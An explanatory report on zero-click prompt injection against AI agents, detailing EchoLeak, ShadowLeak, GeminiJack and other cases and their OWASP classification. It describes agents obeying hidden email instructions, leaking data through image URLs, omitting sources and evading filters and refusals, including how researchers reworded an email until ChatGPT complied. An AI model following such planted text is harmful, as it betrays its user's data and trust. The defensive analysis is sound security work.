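# Zero-click attacks on AI agents and how OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST classify them

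## How an agent can be attacked without a click

An AI agent that handles email, web pages or shared documents reads a lot of text that strangers wrote. In a zero-click attack, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in that text. The agent reads them during its ordinary work and follows them, even though its user has not opened, clicked or approved anything from the attacker. The user may never see the text. Depending on the agent's tools, the attack can leak a file, forward a password or run a malicious program on the user's computer.

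### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives almost the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is any function that the software lets the model use, such as searching a mailbox, fetching a web page or running a command.

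*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. If it returns a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request before the model returns a final answer.

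A model's context window holds everything it reads at one step, including system instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The contents accumulate until the conversation approaches the window's maximum size. In Codex, each new prompt repeats the whole previous prompt and adds new material at the end, and a follow-up message from the user also carries the earlier conversation. Bolin explains this as a way to save computation, but it also keeps a document fetched at the agent's third step in the model's input at the thirtieth. Instructions inside that document can therefore take effect well after the agent fetched it.

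### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Many websites inserted whatever a visitor typed into a form directly into a command in SQL, the language databases accept, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command and the visitor's value separately, and the database engine treats the value as data, whatever it contains.

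Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 on the model of SQL injection. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text, but the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes this difference to how language models process input in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model turns its whole input into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. It has no separate channel for data. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that line as a command.

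Developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex attaches a role to each item in its initial prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool output arrives as a distinct type of item. These labels give the model some indication of where a passage came from. But a role only signals how much weight the passage should carry, and no part of the software enforces it in the way a database engine ensures that a parameter is treated as data. David C groups labelling with training models to prefer real instructions and running detectors over incoming text. All of these make a successful injection less likely, but in his view none of them rules it out.

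He therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. This implies limiting what the model can do, since nobody can guarantee which inputs will manipulate it. He presents permanent vulnerability as likely, not proven. His argument rests on how current models work, so a different architecture could overturn it.

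Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in its consequences. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) find that SQL injection mostly damages the database behind one application, while prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to access. They add that the results of prompt injection vary from run to run, so the same planted text can fail once and work the next time.

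### Direct, indirect and zero-click attacks

Prompt injection usually means input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. The input need not be hostile, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* includes input from both legitimate and malicious users. Willison prefers to limit the term to the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as a problem of embarrassing chatbot answers.

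Brodt and colleagues divide prompt injection by the user's role. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the manipulative input. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker places the input in a web page, document or email that the application later retrieves. Indirect injection takes the attacker little effort per victim, because one poisoned page can affect every user whose agent fetches it. Zero-click attacks on agents are indirect by nature, since a user who types the attack has taken part in it.

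Some guidance calls the harmful cases agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Under that definition, hidden text that only skews a summary is indirect prompt injection but not hijacking. However, CAISI's later *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treats the two terms as synonyms.

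A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything belonging to the attacker. A one-click attack needs one such act, usually a click on a link. The same weakness can allow either, so "zero-click" describes the victim's part in the attack rather than a kind of flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes two versions in which the model followed the attacker's email. In one, the assistant's answer contained a link that leaked data if the user clicked it. In the other, the answer contained an image that the user's software fetched automatically. If an agent asks permission before a harmful action and an inattentive user approves it, the attack is a prompt injection but not a zero-click attack.

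Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 9.0 and above critical under the current versions. One component of the score, User Interaction, records the victim's part in an attack. Its possible values are None and Required in version 3.1, and None, Passive and Active in version 4.0. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in its reference page *User Interaction* that None applies when an attacker can succeed "without interaction from any human user, other than the attacker".

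That value suits zero-click attacks, though attacks on assistants fit it loosely. The metric also covers whether a "user-initiated process" must take part, and many assistants read a mailbox only after their user has asked for something. A strict assessor could score that request as Required interaction under version 3.1, and perhaps as Passive under version 4.0, which reserves Passive for limited, involuntary contact with the system and the attacker's material. So far, assessors have not done this in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVD disagreed about EchoLeak's overall severity, but both recorded that it needed no user interaction, even though the victim had to ask Copilot something. On that precedent, asking one's own assistant for a summary does not count as a click.

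### The five stages

Suppose the office manager of a small building firm has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, read messages and send replies. Every morning she asks it to summarise the overnight mail. An attack on her would have five stages.

1. The attacker plants text. He sends her what looks like a supplier's price list. Below the prices, in lettering that matches the background, he has written directions for her assistant to find the latest message about bank details and send it to an outside address. He needs only her email address to do this. Brodt and colleagues describe a second way of hiding such text, with characters that a model reads but a screen does not display.

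2. The agent retrieves it. The manager asks for her summary, the model issues a tool call for the unread messages, and the software copies all of them into the context window, the price list included. The assistant has so far done exactly what she installed it to do.

3. The model follows it. Along with material for the summary, the model produces a tool call that searches for bank details. It might not have done so. CAISI points out that because a model's output varies between attempts, an attacker who can repeat the attack cheaply is more likely to get through in the end, and another email costs him almost nothing.

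4. A tool call or automatic rendering carries out the effect. The assistant has permission to send mail, so the software executes the model's request to send this message as it would any other. If the assistant had no such permission, the attacker could aim at the display instead. The model would write an answer containing an image whose web address included the stolen text, and the chat window would pass that text to the attacker's server in the act of fetching the image.

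5. Data leaves or a system changes. In this case the bank details reach the attacker while the manager reads an ordinary summary. An agent with other tools could do other damage. CAISI's test scenarios include an agent that downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address, and one that sends phishing messages to everyone its user is due to meet.

The attacker may not need to overcome the model's safety training at the third stage. Brodt and colleagues observe that getting the planted text into the context window can be enough if it requests something the model would normally do. A mail assistant, for example, routinely searches for messages and forwards them. These actions become harmful when they serve the attacker's purpose instead of the user's, which is hard to tell from the tool call alone. This is called tool misuse in security guidance, meaning harmful use of a tool that the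 agent is allowed to call.

A defender can also control some stages more reliably than others. The model follows planted text with some probability, but retrieval and execution happen in conventional software, where a developer can write a rule that always holds, such as allowing the assistant to send mail only to addresses inside the firm. David C recommends putting most of the effort into safeguards of this kind. He also repeats a principle from a public exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant would then lose access to sensitive tools while it was processing mail from strangers.

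To describe longer attacks, Brodt and colleagues propose a seven-stage "kill chain", a military term that security analysts use for the sequence of steps in an intrusion. The first stage, initial access, covers the planting and retrieval of the text, and the last, actions on objective, covers the effect and its outcome. The five stages between them are jailbreaking, reconnaissance, persistence in the agent's memory, a command channel back to the attacker, and spread to other systems or users. The attack on the manager's mailbox uses almost none of these five. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and counted at least 21 that passed through four or more stages, although their introduction puts the number at 15. Either figure indicates that many documented attacks do more than steal one message. They acknowledge that attackers skip and merge stages, and they describe the chain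 as a tool for thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through planted text only if the agent can access that data and send it out. In June 2025, Willison wrote that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that an attacker could use to extract the data. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta".

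The manager's assistant meets all three conditions with its mail tools alone. Her mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public issue reports that an attacker might have filed, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them. The outward channel is often the least obvious of the three. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image.

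To show how common the combination is, Willison listed 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. These were researchers' reports, so they are evidence of how widespread the weakness was but don't measure how often criminals exploited it. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. This stops the theft, but the model remains as likely as before to follow planted text. It also doesn't help users who connect tools from several suppliers to one agent, since each tool may be harmless alone and the three conditions may arise only when the tools are combined.

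Closing the outward channel also does not stop an attacker who wants to cause damage rather than steal data. Such an attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can alter something. An assistant that cannot contact the outside world could still delete the manager's mail.

### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Security teams can use guidance from three organisations to classify an attack like the one on the mailbox. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Hundreds of AI security experts contributed to its latest list for applications built on language models, according to OWASP (2026). MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the aims and methods of adversaries who attack AI systems. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency that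 publishes the AI Risk Management Framework and companion documents, which give organisations voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI.

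## EchoLeak and later zero-click cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could obtain confidential data from an employee's Copilot session by sending that employee a single email. The security start-up Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 after discovering it, and published its findings on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

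*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the account given by Aim, which found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral later analysed the attack from public data without reproducing it, so the technical details depend on Aim's tests. Aim sells protection for AI systems and had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical.

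### How EchoLeak worked

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email, which could come from any address and needed no malware. Aim worded the email's instructions as guidance for the employee and spread them through a long text on everyday office subjects, which made Copilot more likely to find some part of it relevant.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for related material and adds it to the context window. The attack therefore started when the employee asked a question that matched part of the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead says that Copilot scans email in the background. But Ravia ties retrieval to the user's question, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot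 at least occasionally. Ravia's account carries more weight because his team ran the attack. He reports that questions on various topics retrieved the email, though he gives no success rate.

Once the email was in the context window, its instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack could expose anything in the context window, including the conversation so far, the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had retrieved from emails, files and chats. An attacker could not search the whole company this way. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that Copilot gives each employee access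 only to their own data, although that can include sensitive material.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through what it displayed. Aim first used a link that the employee had to click, then replaced it with an image that the employee's browser fetched automatically.

Four safeguards should have prevented this:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed instructions that read like a message to a colleague.
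- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- A content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains. Aim found Microsoft services on the approved list that would fetch an outside address on request. One required the employee to accept an invitation first. Another, in Teams, required nothing, which made the attack zero-click.
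- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers. The email told it to leave this source out, and it did.

The link filter and the image policy were conventional software rules, which a developer can enforce every time. Both ran as written but failed because the filter covered too few cases and the policy allowed services that forwarded requests to outside parties. Conventional rules are more dependable than a model's judgement, but only against the routes developers have anticipated.

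Reddy and Gujral compare possible defences in a table. They expect that a stricter image policy or human approval would stop the final leak, but that labelling text in the prompt as trusted or untrusted would not be enough by itself. They describe the comparison as theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, yet they refer to "our tests" in one passage. The paper is also inconsistent about a rule that keeps outside email out of answers to internal questions. They write that EchoLeak would fail by design under this rule, but their table marks the rule as failing against the zero-click leak.

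### The fix and its limits

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was unusually long, partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new type of problem. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further issues in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, as confirmed by Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

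The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make it harder for planted text to reach Copilot and for data to leave, but Gruss argued that a lasting solution would need a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

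It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves before the fix. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk, which suggests some non-default configurations were safer.

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft's advisory marks it as not exploited, and Gruss knew of no targeted customers. This assurance depends heavily on Microsoft, which holds the server records. Victims could hardly have reported the attack, because Copilot concealed the email's role and the leak would have looked like a broken image.

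Aim's claim to have found the first zero-click AI vulnerability also needs some qualification. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of data-theft attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 against the same assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. He argues that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious item or greatly limited what the attacker could steal, and that EchoLeak did neither.

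### Two severity scores

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the flaw's records, contains one CVSS score from Microsoft and another from the US National Vulnerability Database. Each score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations that records the assessor's choices.

| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Score (version 3.1) | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |
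| Scope | Changed (S:C) | Unchanged (S:U) |
| Integrity impact | Low (I:L) | None (I:N) |
| Exploitability sub-score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact sub-score | 4.7 | 3.6 |

Both assessors judged that an attacker could work over a network (AV:N), with little difficulty (AC:L), without an account (PR:N) and without user interaction (UI:N). They also rated the loss of confidentiality as high (C:H) and saw no effect on the availability of the service (A:N).

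Microsoft and the database disagreed about scope and integrity. Scope is "changed" (S:C) when a flaw in one component harms resources that a different security authority controls. Microsoft recorded the scope as changed, and the database recorded it as unchanged (S:U). Microsoft also recorded a low impact on integrity (I:L), which covers unauthorised changes to data, while the database recorded none (I:N). Neither record gives reasons. Microsoft may have reasoned that the flaw exposed mailboxes and files outside Copilot, and that the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer. Under the CVSS formula, changing the scope alone would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from a judgement about where Copilot's boundary lies.

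The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment on 14 June 2025. It recorded no known exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. According to the change history in the tracking site CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, the entry for command injection in a standard list of software weaknesses. The record now uses CWE-74, a broader entry for injection.

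### Attacks through other channels

EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to fetch an image, but Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that worked without the browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents before writing a report, and that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that tell the agent to find an employee's name and address in another email and open a URL containing them.

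The attack began when the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the planted email along with the genuine ones and opened the attacker's address with its browsing tool. OpenAI's servers made this request, so it never passed through the user's computer or the company's network, where security software might have detected it. Radware found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open. Attacks that leak data through displayed images face tighter limits, because ChatGPT checks an image's address before showing it.

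The agent at first refused plain requests to send personal data to an outside address, and when Radware tried a suspicious address, the agent searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware's researchers studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, identified the tool that could open a page directly, and revised the email until the attack worked. The final version also had the agent disguise the data before sending it, so that a later check did not recognise it. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. In the example, the user's request concerned the same subject as the planted email, so the result may not carry over to other requests.

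Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without informing the researchers, and acknowledged on 3 September that it was resolved. Radware does not describe the fix. It demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but expects the same method to work through other services that users can connect to Deep Research, including shared drives, calendars, Teams and GitHub.

The security company Zenity had already shown a different attack on ChatGPT, called AgentFlayer. *CVE-2025-32711* summarises an August 2025 Hackread report that describes it as a way to steal data from Google Drive and other services connected to ChatGPT. Like EchoLeak, AgentFlayer relied on the user's software displaying content that the attacker controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. A company could in principle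 observe the resulting request from its own network, which it could not do with ShadowLeak.

Attackers can also plant text in material that colleagues share. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a 2026 survey of attacks on business AI systems, describes GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Security found in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search. The attacker puts instructions in a shared Google document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later runs an ordinary search, the system retrieves the item and the model follows its instructions to look for material such as budgets or private emails. An image address in the answer then carries the results to the attacker. The planted item can remain after the first theft and affect later searches. Intrinsec's entry does not record a fix.

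Noma also found GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI features of Grafana, a program that companies use to monitor their computer systems. The planted text could be in external data that Grafana processed or in part of a web address, so the attacker did not need to send a message or document. The text made the AI system display a resource from the attacker's server, and the request for that resource could carry sensitive data. Like EchoLeak, the attack combined prompt injection with ordinary software flaws, here in how Grafana checked web addresses and in safeguards on the user's side. The case matters for classification because monitoring data rarely looks like a message from a stranger, and a company that screens only its email would miss the attack.

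### Use against real targets

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, GeminiJack and GrafanaGhost are all demonstrations by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* states that ShadowLeak is not evidence of a campaign against the public.

The best-documented injected text in actual use in 2026 came from businesses promoting themselves. In February, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. According to Intrinsec, websites offered "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

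An assistant that stores such an instruction in its memory may favour the company in later conversations, including those about health or finance. The figures count attempts and do not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their advice. The practice is not a zero-click attack, because the visitor must press the button. Intrinsec classifies it as indirect prompt injection through retrieved content, which is a loose fit because the text arrives as the user's prompt, although the user did not write it.

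Intrinsec's survey lists 16 research cases and 20 real incidents across 12 types of threat. For indirect prompt injection through retrieved content, it lists three research cases and two real incidents, one of which is AI Recommendation Poisoning. For the misuse of agents and their tools, it lists three of each. For unsafe handling of a model's output, which includes leaks through images, it lists no real incidents and five research cases, some of which also appear under other headings.

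These numbers do not measure how common each attack is, because Intrinsec chose the reports it considered most outstanding and relevant. They do suggest that the image leak central to EchoLeak and GeminiJack has been much easier to find in researchers' reports than in accounts of crime. Successful thefts of this kind may also leave few traces to report.

### Whether the attacks were really zero-click

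The researchers who found these attacks use "zero-click" more loosely than the term suggests, since each attack still depends on something the user does. The third step in Radware's description of ShadowLeak is to wait for the user to give the agent a task, and the user must already have connected Gmail. Radware still writes that the attack worked with no user action, and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that it required no user interaction. GeminiJack takes effect only when an employee searches for something, and EchoLeak only when an employee asks Copilot a question.

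None of these three attacks is zero-click if the term means that the user does nothing at all. An attack on an agent that processes incoming mail without waiting for a request would meet that standard. All three qualify if the term means only that the user does not open, click or approve anything from the attacker. ShadowLeak is the least clear case, because the user asked the agent to read the day's emails and the attacker's was among them, but the user did not choose that email and had no reason to know it was there.

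The looser meaning is more useful to defenders. Companies train their employees to avoid suspicious links and attachments, but that training would not have stopped EchoLeak or GeminiJack. An employee could have ignored the attacker's message and still lost data by using the assistant as intended. By contrast, a cautious visitor could avoid AI Recommendation Poisoning by not pressing the button.

Whether the employee's question counts as user interaction also affects the official severity. If Microsoft had counted it and left every other component unchanged, EchoLeak's CVSS score would have been 8.2 (High) instead of 9.3 (Critical). The National Vulnerability Database's score would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.5 (Medium).

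## OWASP's list for LLM applications: prompt injection and excessive agency

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten kinds of risk in software built on large language models (LLMs), whereas a CVSS score rates one flaw in one product. A security team can use the list to name what went wrong in a case like EchoLeak and to find advice on preventing the next one. OWASP published the first list in 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024, and the current edition in August 2026.

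The list is community guidance and has no legal force. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says it is not a compliance framework, although companies can relate its entries to their duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has legally required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, with penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But Constantin (2026) observes, in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. A firm that gives its own assistant too many permissions may therefore have nothing to report under the Act, even though OWASP's list describes the mistake.

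The 2026 edition kept the ten categories of 2025 but renumbered eight of them, so an entry number is ambiguous without its year. "LLM06" was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption. Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

| 2026 entry | Name | 2025 entry | Role in an attack |
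|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | LLM01:2025 | Entry point |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2025 | Impact |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | LLM06:2025 | Amplifier |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | LLM03:2025 | Entry point |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04:2025 | Entry point |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10:2025 | Impact |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | LLM09:2025 | Impact |
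| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07:2025 (as System Prompt Leakage) | Amplifier |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08:2025 | Amplifier |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05:2025 | Amplifier |

The roles in the last column come from a three-ring diagram in the 2026 edition, described in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026). An attack enters at the outer ring, worsens in the middle ring and does its damage at the centre. According to Eric, OWASP drew the four amplifiers with dashed borders because they can sit in more than one ring. For example, an attack can start at a tool that an attacker has already compromised.

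A zero-click theft usually crosses all three rings. In the attack on the office manager's mailbox, hidden text misleads the model through prompt injection, the assistant's ability to send mail lets it leak data, and the impact is the disclosure of the bank details. Several entries therefore usually apply to the same attack, and a team that picks only one will usually lose information.

### Prompt injection (LLM01:2026)

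OWASP uses the broad definition of prompt injection, which includes input from users who mean no harm. Eric reports that OWASP traces the weakness to the model's failure to separate instructions from data, as David C does.

The 2026 entry covers more routes into the model than its predecessor. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, quotes OWASP's view that the exposed surface is "everywhere a model reads untrusted input". This includes tool output as well as the familiar routes of emails, web pages and shared documents. Many developers now connect models to outside data and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and each connection brings in text that the model reads without any boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

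Attackers can also hide instructions in images, audio or video, which OWASP calls cross-modal injection. A model that can interpret images can read a sentence written in a picture, but a filter that scans only text input will miss it. Invicti describes this method as increasingly viable and mostly undefended, but gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

A planted instruction can affect later sessions if the agent saves it to long-term memory or if it sits in a document collection that the agent searches. GeminiJack used a planted document in such a collection. In either case, the instruction can affect every later session that reads from that store, and deleting the conversation in which the attack was discovered would not remove it.

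OWASP's new material on agents includes a risk called trusted-surface indirect injection. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces the passage. An attacker plants text in a channel that the organisation trusts but that requires little privilege to write to, such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The user's model reads the text and acts with the user's higher privileges. It might copy out private code, dump a database or change the settings of a programmer's editor, none of which the attacker could do directly. This is another example of the confused deputy. Screening only messages from outside the company is not enough, because a support ticket looks like internal business by the time an agent reads it.

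Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective against prompt injection to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to design the surrounding system to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

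This moves much of the defence against LLM01:2026 into other entries. Two of the specific measures, giving the model the least privilege it needs and requiring human approval for risky actions, also limit excessive agency. Eric compared the mitigations of all ten entries and found that six rely on a small shared set of controls: least privilege, permission checks outside the model, and validation of output before another program uses it. The six are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and output handling. A team can start on these controls before deciding which entry an attack belongs to.

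The advice is harder to follow for an agent that is useful because it reads strangers' emails and acts on them. A builder's assistant would be safer if it could not send anything outside the firm, but then it could not answer customers.

### Excessive agency (LLM03:2026)

Excessive agency is the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. It makes no difference whether an attacker manipulated the model or the model simply made a mistake. OWASP names three root causes, which the office manager's assistant can illustrate:

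- Excessive functionality means that the agent has functions its task does not require. If the manager only wants summaries, a mail connector that can also send and delete messages gives the assistant too much. OWASP also has in mind open-ended tools that fail to reject commands outside their purpose, such as a tool meant to fetch one report that will run any command it receives.
- Excessive permissions means that a necessary function reaches too far into other systems. The assistant has to search her mailbox, but the search tool might sign in with an administrator's account that can open every mailbox in the firm.
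- Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes consequential steps without an independent check. The assistant might send a message to an address the manager has never written to without showing it to her first.

One tool can have excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, but each problem has a different remedy: removing the function, narrowing the account's permissions, or adding a check. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's corresponding advice is to minimise the number of tools, what each tool can do, and the permissions each tool holds.

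Steve Wilson founded the list and co-led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros. In Constantin's summary, Wilson recommends that developers choose read-only tools over general connectors, make requests under the user's own limited identity, put a policy enforcement point between the model and the systems it affects, and require human approval for anything hard to reverse. Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises reading his column with both roles in mind. Some of these controls hold up better than others when checked against known attacks.

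Read-only access would have protected the manager from the theft by email, provided she could do without automatic replies. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could not send email and the data left through an image. In ShadowLeak, the agent leaked data by opening a web page whose address contained the stolen text. Most developers would call opening a page a read operation, but a tool that can read from the open web can also send data to it. A developer who sorts tools into "read" and "write" may therefore classify a dangerous tool as safe.

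Limiting an agent to its user's own permissions is a sound way to contain an attack. Citadelo, a security-testing company, recommends in its checklist for the 2026 list that an agent never be able to do more than the person asking. But EchoLeak worked even though Copilot already restricted each employee to their own data. In an indirect injection, the attacker uses the victim's access, so the victim's own mail and files remain exposed. Trusted-surface injection depends on this use of the victim's access.

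A policy enforcement point is conventional software that checks each requested action against fixed rules before carrying it out. It would have suited ShadowLeak, where Radware found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open. It can fail when its rules are incomplete, as Microsoft's list of approved domains was in EchoLeak.

Human approval fails if the user approves requests without reading them. It works best when requests are rare, because a user who is asked about every message will soon approve out of habit.

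### How the other entries cover a leak

LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure describes the outcome of most zero-click attacks, in which confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel, but it describes their cause less well. In Infosecurity Magazine's typical case, users accidentally enter sensitive data that the model later exposes to others. EchoLeak's victims made no such mistake. Their employer had deliberately given Copilot access to the mailbox, which it needed to do its job. Classifying EchoLeak under this entry alone would suggest training employees not to paste secrets into chatbots, which would not have helped. Limiting which data sources the model can reach, which OWASP also recommends under this entry, would at least have reduced the loss.

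LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling concerns software that accepts a model's output without checking it. For example, a browser might run a script in an answer, or a database might execute a command the model wrote. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition extends the entry to programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in the output, and to terminals and programming tools that act on control codes hidden in text. The addition of automatic fetching fits the image-based data leaks in EchoLeak and GeminiJack.

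ShadowLeak falls outside that extension because no display was involved. Its agent called an unrestricted browsing tool, which belongs under excessive agency. Two thefts that look identical to the victim can therefore fall under different entries and need different repairs, either to the program that displays answers or to the tool's permissions.

Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to last, further than any other entry, even as OWASP widened its scope. Invicti thinks this happened because the risks above it became more urgent, not because the risk itself shrank. The low rank is misleading for zero-click data theft, because image leaks recur across the research cases and a team that stopped halfway down the list would leave that channel open. OWASP's ring diagram, in which attacks move inward and defence works outward from the centre, implies a better order. Eric takes it to mean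 that a team should first decide which impact it can least tolerate, then work back through the weaknesses that lead to it.

LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure replaced an entry about leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and other material that the software gives the model but does not show the user. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. An attacker who knows the model's rules and tools can write a more precise injection and choose the most useful tool to misuse. Radware's researchers did something similar when they learned from ChatGPT's displayed reasoning which tool to target.

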